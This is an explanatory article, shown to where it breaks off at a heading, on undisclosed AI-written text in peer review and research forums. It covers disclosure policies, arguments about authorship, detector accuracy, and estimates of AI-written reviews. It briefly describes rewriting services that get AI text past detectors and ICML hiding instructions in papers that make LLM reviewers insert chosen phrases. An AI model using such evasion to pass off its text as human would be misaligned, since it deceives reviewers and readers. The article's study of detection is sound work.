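# Undisclosed AI participants in scientific forums, peer review and technical communities

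## What is an undisclosed AI participant, and why does it matter who wrote a text?

An undisclosed AI participant is an AI system whose writing enters a discussion or an evaluation without anyone telling the readers that an AI wrote it. In Ctrl. Alt. Tim's *Here is a revised version of your review with improved clarity* (2025), a researcher described a manuscript review that had ChatGPT's output pasted straight into it. As far as the researcher could tell, no person had written the review.

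ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models (LLMs), systems trained to produce text. Their output now appears in conference reviews, grant applications, research forums and open-source software projects. Usually a person posts it, but sometimes the poster is an AI agent, an LLM that someone has set up to open accounts, post and reply with little or no human checking.

It is unclear how much of the review the chatbot wrote. The title of the researcher's post seems to repeat the pasted line, and a chatbot offers "a revised version of your review" when someone has given it a review to revise. The reviewer may have read the manuscript, formed a view and asked only for smoother English, or the chatbot may have written the first version too. *AI's latest casualty*, a post about the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), complains more generally that a researcher cannot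 know whether a reviewer used an LLM for style, for the whole review or for something in between.

### A scale of involvement

| Step | What the LLM does | What the person supplies | Do common rules require disclosure? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correction | Fixes spelling and grammar | Ideas, judgement, wording | Usually not |
| Polishing | Rephrases sentences | Ideas, judgement, first wording | Depends on the venue and the extent |
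| Drafting from notes | Turns notes into prose | Ideas and judgement | Usually |
| Full writing | Supplies ideas, judgement and prose | A prompt, perhaps a check | Yes, where the venue allows it at all |
| Agent with its own account | Also chooses what to post and when | The initial set-up | Rules written for human authors fit badly |

Most journals require authors to disclose AI use but exempt basic spelling and grammar help, according to Saver in *Classifying AI use in writing for publication*. Authors therefore have to disclose some kinds of polishing but not others. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), by a group of scientific publishers, lists nine classes of AI use. One is refining language for clarity, which STM's earlier guidelines exempt from disclosure. Significant rewriting is in a different class, together with generating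 text from prompts, and translation has its own class. STM lets each publisher decide which classes authors must declare.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) goes further in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which says that authors, reviewers and editors should all name the tool they used and its purpose. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, has stricter disclosure rules for reviewers than for authors. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, reviewers who let an LLM generate or edit any part of a review must disclose it and submit the original assessment they wrote themselves. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, authors must disclose help with hypotheses, proofs, experimental design or translation, but disclosing AI drafting or editing for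 readability is only recommended. The stricter rule for reviewers seems defensible, because a paper contains results that other people can check, while a review is mostly one person's judgement.

The European Association of Science Editors' *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024) warns that editors may struggle to distinguish text that an AI drafted and the author edited from text that the author drafted and an AI edited. When an AI writes the whole text, the difficulty is responsibility. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

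### How peer review and forums work

At an AI conference, organisers send each paper to several reviewers, who write critiques and give scores. Some are reciprocal reviewers, authors who must review other papers to submit their own. ICML requires this, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. The authors then reply in a rebuttal. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, reads the exchange and recommends a decision. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions and collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four per reviewer.

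A journal works on a smaller scale. An editor picks the reviewers, reads their reports and may decide against their recommendations. Ctrl. Alt. Tim, who also edits, has recommended minor revisions when two reviewers wanted rejection, and has rejected a paper with several positive reviews.

Funders add a panel. The US National Institutes of Health reviews each grant application first for scientific merit and then for relevance to its mission, according to NIH's *The Peer Review Process*. NIMH's *Peer Review Process* says that most members of the first panel are scientists from outside the federal government. According to slides from the National Cancer Institute, an officer assigns an application to three or more reviewers five to six weeks before the meeting, the reviewers submit written critiques and preliminary scores, and the panel discusses about half of the applications. Panel members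 then give final scores, which NIH averages and multiplies by ten, as the University of Arizona explains to its applicants. An advisory council carries out the second review.

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) write in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that none of these peer review systems has explicit rules for how reviewers turn criteria such as soundness and novelty into recommendations, or for how chairs or editors turn recommendations into decisions. The prose of a review can therefore matter as much as its score.

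Readers on a research forum evaluate work in public, after it is published. On LessWrong, a site about reasoning and decision-making where many AI safety researchers post, readers vote posts and comments up or down. These votes add up to a user's karma, and users with more karma cast heavier votes. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also weights votes by karma. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists a strong vote as worth 1 point from a new account, 6 points at 1,000 karma and 16 at 500,000. LessWrong's moderators also check new users' first contributions before they appear, and pick about three posts a week to send to a mailing list of more than 30,000 people. An account that earned its karma with AI-written posts would have the same voting power as any other account with that much karma.

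### Text as testimony

The fullest argument that authorship matters comes from the LessWrong writer TsviBT, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). It has four steps:

1. When people exchange words, they care mainly about the mind that produced the words.
2. LLM text, as of 2025, has no such mind behind it.
3. LLM text therefore cannot do what human text does in communication.
4. So nobody should share it as though a person had written it, and readers should not read it that way.

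One objection to the first step is that "text screens off thought". If two people arrive at the same text by different routes, readers see only the text, so the route should make no difference. TsviBT answers that readers do more than take in a text's claims. Most of what people tell each other is hard to check, so readers keep track of who has been right about what, and trust one person on mathematics and another on photography. Someone who asserts something risks some of that reputation. They also offer to answer questions about it, such as what an unclear term means, which alternatives they discarded, and where they are least sure. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer and later dismisses it as AI output has taken credit for the assertion without accepting the risk to their reputation.

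TsviBT also argues against posting LLM text, whether or not it contains something surprising. If it does and the poster has not investigated the surprising part, they don't know enough to publish it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing in the text is surprising, there is little reason to post it. The second case is weak because, as a commenter on TsviBT's post replied, making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has.

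The second step drew the most criticism. TsviBT claimed that no mind behind LLM text investigates anything or corrects itself, and a commenter pointed to a reasoning model that had written code and corrected its own work on a scientific task. TsviBT then defended a narrower claim, that LLMs lack the deeper processes that generate new concepts. Since then, agents that run experiments over many hours have made the broad claim harder to defend. But the conclusion can hold without the second step. A LessWrong moderator argued that it is enough that someone else produced the text. If a reader asks why the poster is so confident about a claim, the poster may reread the sentence and find that they are not. A commenter similarly argued that even if LLMs have minds, their text is "not *your* testimony".

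With that repair, the argument no longer rules out an openly labelled agent that keeps a memory and answers questions, since such an agent could in principle build a reputation of its own. One LessWrong commenter proposed letting such agents post under their own names and earn karma. When an agent is unlabelled, readers attribute its record to the wrong name.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, has made this argument a personal rule. Any text on his blog that expresses an opinion or uses "I" is his own, and he uses LLMs only to proofread it. He lets them write software documentation but removes sentences such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because they give a reason he never had.

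### Effort and independence

Writing used to take more effort than reading, and readers could presume that someone who spent an afternoon on an essay thought it worth the time. Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* proposes a norm for forums that writing a comment should never take the author much less effort than reading it takes the readers. The imbalance grows with the audience. An LLM can produce a post in under a minute, but if 300 people each spend five minutes on it, they spend 25 hours in total. Gwern also objects that such a post adds nothing, since any reader could have asked the same chatbot the same question.

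This argument permits much more AI use than TsviBT's. Gwern is happy for people to use AI if they check that the references exist, test the claims and improve the text before posting, because they have then put in the effort at a different point. But a fluent page looks the same to readers whether its poster spent three hours on it or skimmed it once, so fluency is no longer evidence of care. Reviewers have a further temptation to skip the effort, because reviewing for a well-known journal brings recognition. Ctrl. Alt. Tim takes an LLM-written review as a sign that the reviewer wants the recognition without the work.

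Independence concerns the group of judges more than any single text. Conferences, journals and funders use several reviewers so that one person's quirks count for less, a design that Wang and colleagues call many-signal review. It works to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes. In TsviBT's everyday example of how it fails, David decides that Alice deserves ostracism because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. Carol and Bob both got their stories from Eve, so David has only one witness when he thinks he has two.

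When two reviewers give the same paper to the same LLM, the area chair is in David's position. This loss of independent judgement can change outcomes, and the calculation is in a later section. The same can happen on a forum, where a dozen posts from one model may pass for a dozen people who agree. Using an LLM to polish a text does much less of this damage than letting it make the judgement. ICML made this distinction in 2026. Under the more permissive of its two policies, reviewers could use an LLM to polish a finished review but not to identify strengths and weaknesses or suggest points to raise.

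Human reviewers are a flawed baseline, though. They often disagree substantially, an early judgement can anchor later ones, and nobody can reliably judge criteria such as novelty at the time of the decision. Wang and colleagues doubt that adding reviewers fixes this, and a few reviewers who agree could still be wrong.

### Judging the text on its merits

Several commenters on TsviBT's post rejected its premise. One said that the meaning of the words is what counts, and that judging a text by the process behind it treats ad hominem attacks as good reasoning. The commenter thought the post's sound advice amounts to "Don't cite dubious sources without checking them out", which applies as much to people as to LLMs. They also thought most recent LLMs are more reliable than most people.

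Ghostwriting is a precedent for undisclosed AI writing. Politicians and executives have long put their names to text that other people wrote, and the public mostly accepts it. Another commenter agreed with the comparison but thought ghostwriting had stayed rare because a ghostwriter costs far more than a few LLM tokens. Scholarly publishing has always been less accepting of the practice. STM notes that publishers often have guidelines for declaring human help with a manuscript, including professional language editing.

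The stronger point for this side is fairness. Most research appears in English, and writing it takes longer for people who learned the language late. Milton Pividori, a researcher, told The Hospitalist that as a non-native speaker he spends much longer on sentence structure and grammar than native speakers do. ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* acknowledges that many uses of AI can be very helpful to such authors. A disclosure rule may penalise them for using it. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* cites a controlled experiment by Li and colleagues in which disclosing AI assistance lowered the average quality ratings of manuscripts and made evaluators disagree more, with the largest effects when the AI had generated content. The lower ratings alone do not show whether this was prejudice, as the merits-only view holds, or a reasonable inference about how far to trust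 claims that readers could not check, as a defender of the testimony argument could answer.

How much authorship matters depends on the kind of text, and a LessWrong commenter gave two extreme examples. One is a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. If readers can easily verify the counterexample, it is valuable no matter who found it. The other example is a collection of Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If an LLM made up the accounts, they are worthless, even if no reader could tell.

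### A correct argument that an LLM drafted

Most forum posts and reviews lie between those extremes. Suppose a researcher notices that a published medical study counted some patients twice. She gives an LLM six lines of notes, gets back a clear, correct 800-word argument, reads it, agrees with it and posts it under her own name.

The merits-only side is right about its central claim. Anyone can check the data for the duplicates, and the LLM's part in the drafting doesn't affect what they find. Her endorsement also answers much of TsviBT's objection, because she found the error, can take questions about it, and will suffer a loss of reputation if she is wrong.

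But an 800-word draft expanded from six lines of notes will contain more than the central claim. It might say that she checked the study's other tables, or that errors like this are common in the field. Readers are unlikely to verify either statement and will take her word for it, but she has given her word only if she noticed those sentences and would have written them herself. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who dictates his posts and has an LLM tidy them, suggested to LessWrong's moderators that authors could state that they stand behind the content as fully as if they had written it. A moderator replied that he did not trust people to make that call correctly. He later said, from experience and without giving figures, that well-regarded users had been getting it wrong too, though less often than newcomers. Nanda answered that if the moderators cannot trust the author, they need some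 other way to judge quality anyway. Both points seem partly right.

The argument in the example is also known to be correct, but real readers don't know that when they decide whether to spend ten minutes on it. They decide partly by the author's name and evident care. A line saying that an LLM drafted the post from her notes would help them, at the risk of the lower ratings that Li and colleagues found.

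If she were reviewing the study for a journal, she could honestly endorse an objection that came from the LLM. But if the LLM had spotted the duplicates and a second reviewer had got the same objection from the same model, the editor would have two reviews making the same correct criticism, with only one source for it.

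## How reliably can AI-written text be detected?

A detector is software that estimates, from a text alone, whether an LLM wrote it. The best detectors now rarely mistake a person's English prose for an LLM's, and they catch nearly everything an LLM writes from a simple prompt. They do worse on text that a person wrote and an LLM edited, and on AI text that someone has reworked to pass as human.

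A detector can produce false positives, which are human texts it marks as AI-written, and false negatives, which are AI texts it misses. Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold leads to fewer false positives but more false negatives.

### How a detector learns

Many early detectors measured how predictable a text was. An LLM gives a probability to each possible next word, and LLM text tends to consist of words with high probabilities. But some human text is predictable too. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the example of the Declaration of Independence, which is in LLMs' training data.

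Pangram, the commercial detector that appears in most recent tests, learns from examples instead. Emi and Spero, who work for the company behind it, describe the method:

1. Collect about 28 million texts that people wrote in 2021 or earlier.
2. For a first batch of these, have an LLM write a "mirror" of each one, with the same topic and length. For a restaurant review, the prompt gives the business, the star rating and the word count.
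3. Train a neural network to tell the originals from the mirrors. The two match in topic and length, so the network has to rely on style.
4. Run the network over the remaining human texts and collect the ones it wrongly marks as AI-written.
5. Add these mistakes to the training set, each with its own mirror, and train again. Repeat until the network stops improving.

The last two steps account for much of the accuracy. Most texts are easy to classify, and adding random examples stopped helping at around 40,000 per type of text. Retraining on the mistakes cut the false positive rate on a reserved set of human texts from 2.29% to 0.02%.

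A small team can build a simpler detector. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained one on ICLR reviews from 2021 and on imitations of them written by a single DeepSeek model. It flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022 and none of 1,887 from 2023. Its false positive rate looks very low, but it is unclear how many reviews by other models it would miss.

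### Grading the amount of editing

The original Pangram detector nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1. This suits a text with one author, but when an LLM paraphrases a person's paragraph, every sentence has two authors. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that estimates how much an LLM has changed a text.

The researchers had LLMs edit human texts under 303 different instructions, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They measured how much each edit changed the text by the distance between the two versions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and by the share of phrases in the edited version that had a close counterpart in the original. They then trained a network to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone. A conference that runs the model on a review doesn't have the reviewer's original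 draft, so the score is a guess at how much the review differs from it.

Cut-offs turn the score into a label. For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) gives 0.16 as the upper limit for human text and 0.63 as the lower limit for AI-generated text, with edited text between them. The commercial product has five categories, including light, medium and heavy editing.

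Detectors score a review's wording, which may come from a different source than its judgement. Someone who reads a paper carefully and lets an LLM rewrite every sentence will get a higher AI score than someone who restates a chatbot's criticisms in their own words. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) included stories that people had written in their own words from an LLM's ideas. Pangram 4.1 correctly classed the prose as human in 96% of these stories, but a journal could not use such a result to determine whether a reviewer's opinions were their own.

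### Independent tests

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and one open detector on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in six genres from novels to résumés, and on matching passages by four LLMs. Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of the human passages in every genre and missed at most 2% of the AI passages for any combination of genre and LLM. GPTZero wrongly flagged up to 2.4% of human passages and missed up to 7% of AI ones, and Originality.ai had similar error rates. The open detector, based on the RoBERTa model, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on genre. These figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's thresholds using the same passages they tested it on.

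Epoch AI, a research group, repeated the test with the versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. With a short, plain prompt, the LLMs got at most 2 of 297 passages past any detector. When the LLMs imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. Scientific writing was the hardest to detect, and about a quarter of those imitations got past Pangram and GPTZero. Detectors may also miss AI-written peer reviews, although reviews are less formal than papers and Epoch AI did not test them.

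A detector that makes no errors on 495 passages could still have a false positive rate high enough to matter at a large conference. If its true rate were 0.6%, it would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in such a test, and that rate would mean about 450 false flags at a conference with 76,000 reviews. Larger tests give more precise estimates. *Frontier models need only one text* reports no false positives for Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English texts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports 2 false positives for Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period. An open detector had flagged 1,593 of those pages.

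Desai and colleagues are not fully independent, since one of the twelve works at Pangram Labs. More surprisingly, they found that specialised detectors no longer have an advantage over general-purpose models. Given one text at a time and a simple prompt, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, with one false positive. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97%. In 2024, GPT-4o had scored only 55% on a smaller sample from the same data. GPT-6.1 Sol is about as accurate as Gemini 4 Carbon and costs $27 per thousand documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. It can also give reasons, which an accused reviewer could at least dispute.

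Checking peer reviews this way may expose the reviewers' identities. The same paper reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given one anonymous review from ICML 2020, named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

The company's own figures are lower still. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one text in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34% for AI text. As a check, Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, ran EditLens on ICLR's 2022 reviews. It labelled none fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly edited.

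The outside tests broadly support the company's claims about false positives, but not the low miss rate it claims for harder material. In 2024 Emi and Spero reported accuracy of at least 98% in seven languages other than English, but Pangram 4 caught only 71% of the non-English AI text in the web study. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the detector versions and texts differ, but I would not rely on the detector for a review in a language other than English.

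The human texts in all these tests mostly date from before ChatGPT, so that the testers could be sure people wrote them. People who read LLM text every day may since have begun to write a little like it, and the old texts cannot show whether detectors now misjudge their writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles from late 2026 that Pangram had labelled human, but nobody knows how many of those flags were mistakes.

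### Reviews that a person wrote and an LLM polished

Many venues let reviewers use an LLM to polish a review but not to write one, so a detector has to distinguish polished reviews from LLM-written ones. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on this task with 50,156 reviews.

The study started with 3,499 reviews from AI conferences held between 2013 and 2017, when no reviewer could have used an LLM. LLMs then produced new versions with different amounts of human input. For the polished versions, the LLM got only the human review, without the paper, and was told to improve the grammar and flow but keep the content. The study excluded any polished review more than 25% longer than the original.

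The table shows the share of reviews that three of the detectors marked as AI-written. The reviews come from the harder part of the data, which has newer LLMs and more varied prompts. Pangram and GPTZero also have a "Mixed" label, which counts here as not AI-written.

| How the review came about | Pangram 3.0 | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT (open) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM wrote it from the paper and the guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% | 72.1% |
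| Same, with general reviewing advice added | 99.3% | 95.8% | 68.2% |
| LLM expanded a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% | 63.1% |
| Person wrote it, LLM polished it | 3.1% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Person wrote it alone | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Pangram labeled about 3% of the polished reviews as fully AI-written. This is far better than a year earlier, when *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that detectors flagged 23% of texts polished by DeepSeek-V3 and 46% of those polished by an older Llama model. But some newer detectors do worse than Pangram. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that its detector, designed for mathematical papers, frequently labels the polished reviews from Saha and colleagues' data as AI-written.

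Vocabulary is probably part of the reason detectors flag AI-polished reviews even when the judgement is entirely the reviewer's. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* reports that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. An LLM that polishes a paragraph leaves the same kind of wording as one that writes it, and the detector analyses only the wording. The choice of LLM also matters. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 and 5.5% of those polished by a smaller Qwen model.

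The other cause is that LLMs sometimes add new points when asked to polish a review. This sometimes happened when the prompt included the paper, set a generous word limit or failed to say that the content should stay the same. Pangram marked around 20% of the reviews from these prompts as AI-written. Some of the criticism did come from the LLM, so those flags are not simply errors, but the reviewer may not have known that the LLM had added anything. For the 3% flagged from the careful prompt, Saha and colleagues checked by hand that the LLM had added no new technical content.

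They conclude that nobody can currently enforce a rule that allows only polishing. I think this is right if a venue would punish a reviewer on one detector's verdict, but too strong if the verdict only starts an inquiry. A complete ban on LLMs is safer for honest reviewers, because Pangram flagged nobody who had written without one. But it labelled 75% of the polished reviews "Human", so it would miss most people who broke a ban by polishing. GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", but it flagged 1% of the reviewers who had used no LLM. Outside peer review, error rates also depend on which labels count as AI use. On college application essays from before ChatGPT, *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false positive rates for both companies' "AI" labels and much higher ones when "Mixed" counted as AI use.

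Some researchers have tried to detect whether the judgements in a review came from a person or an LLM. LLMs tend to make similar points about the same paper, so a review that makes those points is suspicious, however it is worded. Saha and colleagues compared each review with 45 LLM reviews of the same paper. Their method caught over 97% of the reviews that LLMs had written without a person's notes, but it also flagged between 4% and 8% of human reviews polished with an LLM, no better than before. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which uses the same idea, correctly identified 91% of AI-written reviews and 92% of polished ones, but it labelled 35% of purely human reviews as polished. Where polishing is banned, that error could lead to false accusations against reviewers who used no AI.

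General-purpose models may do better. Desai and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised human ideas behind AI prose 99% of the time in a sample of 860 documents of many kinds. If that holds for reviews at a real conference, it would considerably weaken Saha and colleagues' conclusion. ICML 2026 avoided relying on style by hiding instructions in papers that made an LLM put chosen phrases into its review.

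### Writers whose first language is not English

The best-known complaint about detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors marked 61% of the essays as AI-written, probably because they looked for predictable text, and people writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions.

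That result describes the detectors of early 2023. Emi and Spero reported in 2024 that Pangram flagged none of the same 91 TOEFL essays, none of 3,907 essays by schoolchildren learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 by university students in Asia. Pangram's training data includes 165,000 texts by people writing in a second language. They also reported that GPTZero's rate on the TOEFL essays had fallen to 7.7% after an update. All these figures come from Pangram, including the one for its competitor GPTZero, and I have found no independent test of comparable size on current detectors. Pangram also flagged none of the human-written reviews in Saha and colleagues' study, which offers indirect support because many reviewers at international conferences are not native English speakers.

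But non-native writers also have more reason to use an LLM for polishing or translation. Saha and colleagues found that translating a review with an LLM produced false positives much as polishing did, while Grammarly-style corrections did not. So a detector that flags unaided native and non-native writers at the same rate could still flag more non-native writers overall, because more of them use the tools that trigger it.

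### How well people do

Most people are poor at detecting AI-written text. Casal and Kessler (2023) asked reviewers for linguistics journals whether a person or ChatGPT had written each of a set of research abstracts, and the reviewers were right 39% of the time. They were experts on language, but ChatGPT was only months old, so few of them could have read much of its output.

Experience using LLMs seems to matter more than training in language for recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether 300 English articles were AI-written. Those who seldom used LLMs did little better than chance. A majority vote of five frequent users was right on 299 of the 300, better than most of the detectors in the study. The frequent users noticed formulaic structure and a lack of originality as well as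 stock vocabulary.

AI-written peer reviews have their own signs. Emi lists bold two- or three-word headings followed by a colon, requests for more experiments much like those already in the paper, and many words for few points. An area chair who uses LLMs daily may well spot such a review, but one reader's suspicion is much weaker evidence than the agreement of five, and finding five careful readers for each of 76,000 reviews would be much harder.

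### What a flag is worth

Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The chance that a flagged text is AI-written depends on how common AI text is among the texts checked, so the 1% error rate does not mean that a flagged text is 99% likely to be AI-written.

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common AI-written text is. If a fifth of 10,000 texts were AI-written, a detector that flags 95% of AI texts and 1% of human ones would flag 1,900 AI texts and 80 human ones, so 96% of its flags would be correct. If only one text in fifty were AI-written, the same detector would flag 190 AI texts and 98 human ones, and only 66% of its flags would be correct.

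Catching every AI text would raise the share of flagged texts that are AI-written only from 66% to 67%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 95%. Venues that punish people should therefore care much more about false positives than about misses. Forums that automatically label posts based on a detector's score, as the EA Forum does, have the same problem, though the consequences are milder. Someone estimating the share of AI text across many reviews can subtract the expected errors, but nobody can do that for a single reviewer.

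Even a low false positive rate can wrongly accuse many reviewers at a large conference. Saha and colleagues calculate that at NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference with over 75,000 reviews, a rate of 0.1% would mean 75 wrongful accusations and a rate of 3% would mean 2,250. The higher figure is a worst case, because 3% is the rate for polished reviews and not all reviews are polished.

These are counts of reviews, and each reviewer writes several. ICLR 2026 had 18,054 reviewers and 76,139 reviews. If people had written every review, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 760 false flags. Errors that fell at random would affect roughly 750 reviewers. If the detector instead mistook certain people's style for AI every time, about 180 reviewers would have all their reviews flagged. Those 180 would be worse off, since four flags out of four look like proof. Pangram 4.1's actual false positive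 rate on English text written without AI help is probably below 0.03%, which would mean at most about two dozen false flags.

### Rewriting and the theoretical limit

Rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect. Saha and colleagues put fully AI-written reviews through a commercial rewriting service, and the share that Pangram marked as "AI" fell from 100% to 45%, with another 48% marked "Mixed". The three open detectors caught none of the rewritten reviews. But when reviewers' own polished texts went through the same service, GPTZero's false positive rate rose from 3% to 66%.

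Could rewriting defeat every possible detector? *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves a limit on detection that depends on how much AI text differs from human text. The difference is measured by the total variation distance (TV), which is the largest gap, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text falls in the set and the probability that a human text does. TV is 0 if the two kinds of text are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

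They measure a detector's performance by its AUROC, which is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The theorem is that for any detector

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

By the definition of TV, a detector that flags a share *f* of human texts can flag at most *f* + TV of AI texts, and no more than all of them. AUROC is the average share of AI texts caught as *f* runs from 0 to 1. Averaging the smaller of *f* + TV and 1 over that range gives the formula.

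If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Such a detector would be useless in practice, because at a false positive rate of 1% it could catch at most 21% of AI texts. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as LLMs got better at imitating people.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to one sample, and that a detector can often use more. Suppose again that TV is 0.2 for a single sentence, so an LLM produces some type of sentence with a probability 20 percentage points higher than a person does. One sentence is weak evidence, but you can count how many of 200 are of this type. If the sentences are independent, a cut-off halfway between the two expected counts misclassifies less than 2% of human texts and less than 2% of LLM texts. More generally, with *n* independent samples the total variation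 distance is at least 1 − 2exp(−*n*·TV²/2), which quickly approaches 1 as *n* grows. For 200 sentences it is at least 0.96, and the theorem's limit on AUROC rises above 0.999.

Both results are correct, and later tests show that ordinary LLM output has stayed easy to tell from human writing, even though LLMs have improved a lot since 2023. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts with almost no false positives only if the total variation distance (TV) between those texts and human writing is about 0.97 or more. The theorem matters more for rewritten text and close imitations, which may overlap much more with human writing.

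The reply depends on the samples being independent, and sentences by one author are not. Saha and colleagues raise this problem for whole papers, which Pangram checks in pieces. If Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished pieces at random, a polished paper of 20 pieces has a negligible chance of having more than half of them flagged. But if the author's style causes the errors, that chance may no longer be negligible. A reviewer who submits four short reviews also provides much less text to test than a forum account with a hundred posts.

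## How much peer review is written by AI?

At large AI conferences in 2025 and 2026, detectors classed about a fifth of reviews as fully AI-written and found some AI text in roughly half or more. Figures for journals are lower. These figures are based on wording, and nobody has measured how many reviewers let an LLM decide what they thought of the paper.

### The first estimates

Reviewers' vocabulary changed soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the reviews for ICLR 2024, the word "meticulous" was about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence as before, and "commendable" about 10 times. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used such changes to estimate how much of the text came from LLMs.

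Detectors were still unreliable on single texts, so they estimated the share without classifying any review. They treated the sentences in a year's reviews as a mixture of two kinds:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Here P is the probability distribution of sentences that people write, Q is the distribution of sentences that an LLM writes, and α is the LLM's share. The method has four steps:

1. Collect reviews from before ChatGPT, in this case from ICLR 2018 to 2022.
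2. Give an LLM papers and the conference's reviewing instructions, and have it write reviews of its own.
3. Count how often each adjective appears in each collection. These rates give P(*x*) and Q(*x*), the probability of any sentence *x* under each distribution, judging only by which adjectives it contains and which it lacks.
4. Find the value of α that makes the new reviews most probable, which is the value that maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(*x*) + αQ(*x*)] over all their sentences.

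Suppose the calculation used a single adjective, which people use in 1 of every 1,000 sentences and the LLM uses in 30. If that adjective appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in the new reviews, the best estimate of α is (4 − 1)/(30 − 1), or about 10%. The real calculation combines all the non-technical adjectives.

The same example shows why the method cannot identify a reviewer who used an LLM. People would have written about 22% of the sentences that contain the adjective, and 97% of the LLM's sentences would not contain it. One sentence is therefore very weak evidence, although thousands together give a quite accurate estimate of the overall share. α also does not show whether a tenth of reviewers had an LLM write their whole reviews or every reviewer had one rewrite a tenth of the text.

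To test the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and LLM reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for ICLR and NeurIPS, and within 2.4 for CoRL, a robotics conference. They estimated the LLM share of the text at 10.6% for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for CoRL 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. The true values may be a little lower, because the method also estimated a share of 1.6% to 2.4% in the last reviews written before ChatGPT. They found no significant rise at 15 journals in the Nature Portfolio.

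When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct only typos and grammar in human reviews, their estimate of LLM text barely changed. But when an LLM expanded a person's bullet points into a full review, their method counted the review as LLM text. The range of 6.5% to 16.9% therefore includes text from reviewers who had read the paper and supplied their own criticisms, and Liang and colleagues say they do not believe that many reviewers had ChatGPT write entire reviews. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline, in reviews with low self-reported confidence, and among reviewers who replied less to the paper's authors.

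Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions*, later applied the method to ICLR reviews up to 2025 and NeurIPS reviews up to 2024. They used it to sort individual reviews into assisted and unassisted, a much harder task than the one Liang and colleagues had tested. They first set aside every review that contained none of the words on a list typical of LLM writing. The reviews they classed as assisted were longer, but this filter could produce some of the difference, since a long review has more chances to contain a listed word.

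### The ICLR 2026 reviews

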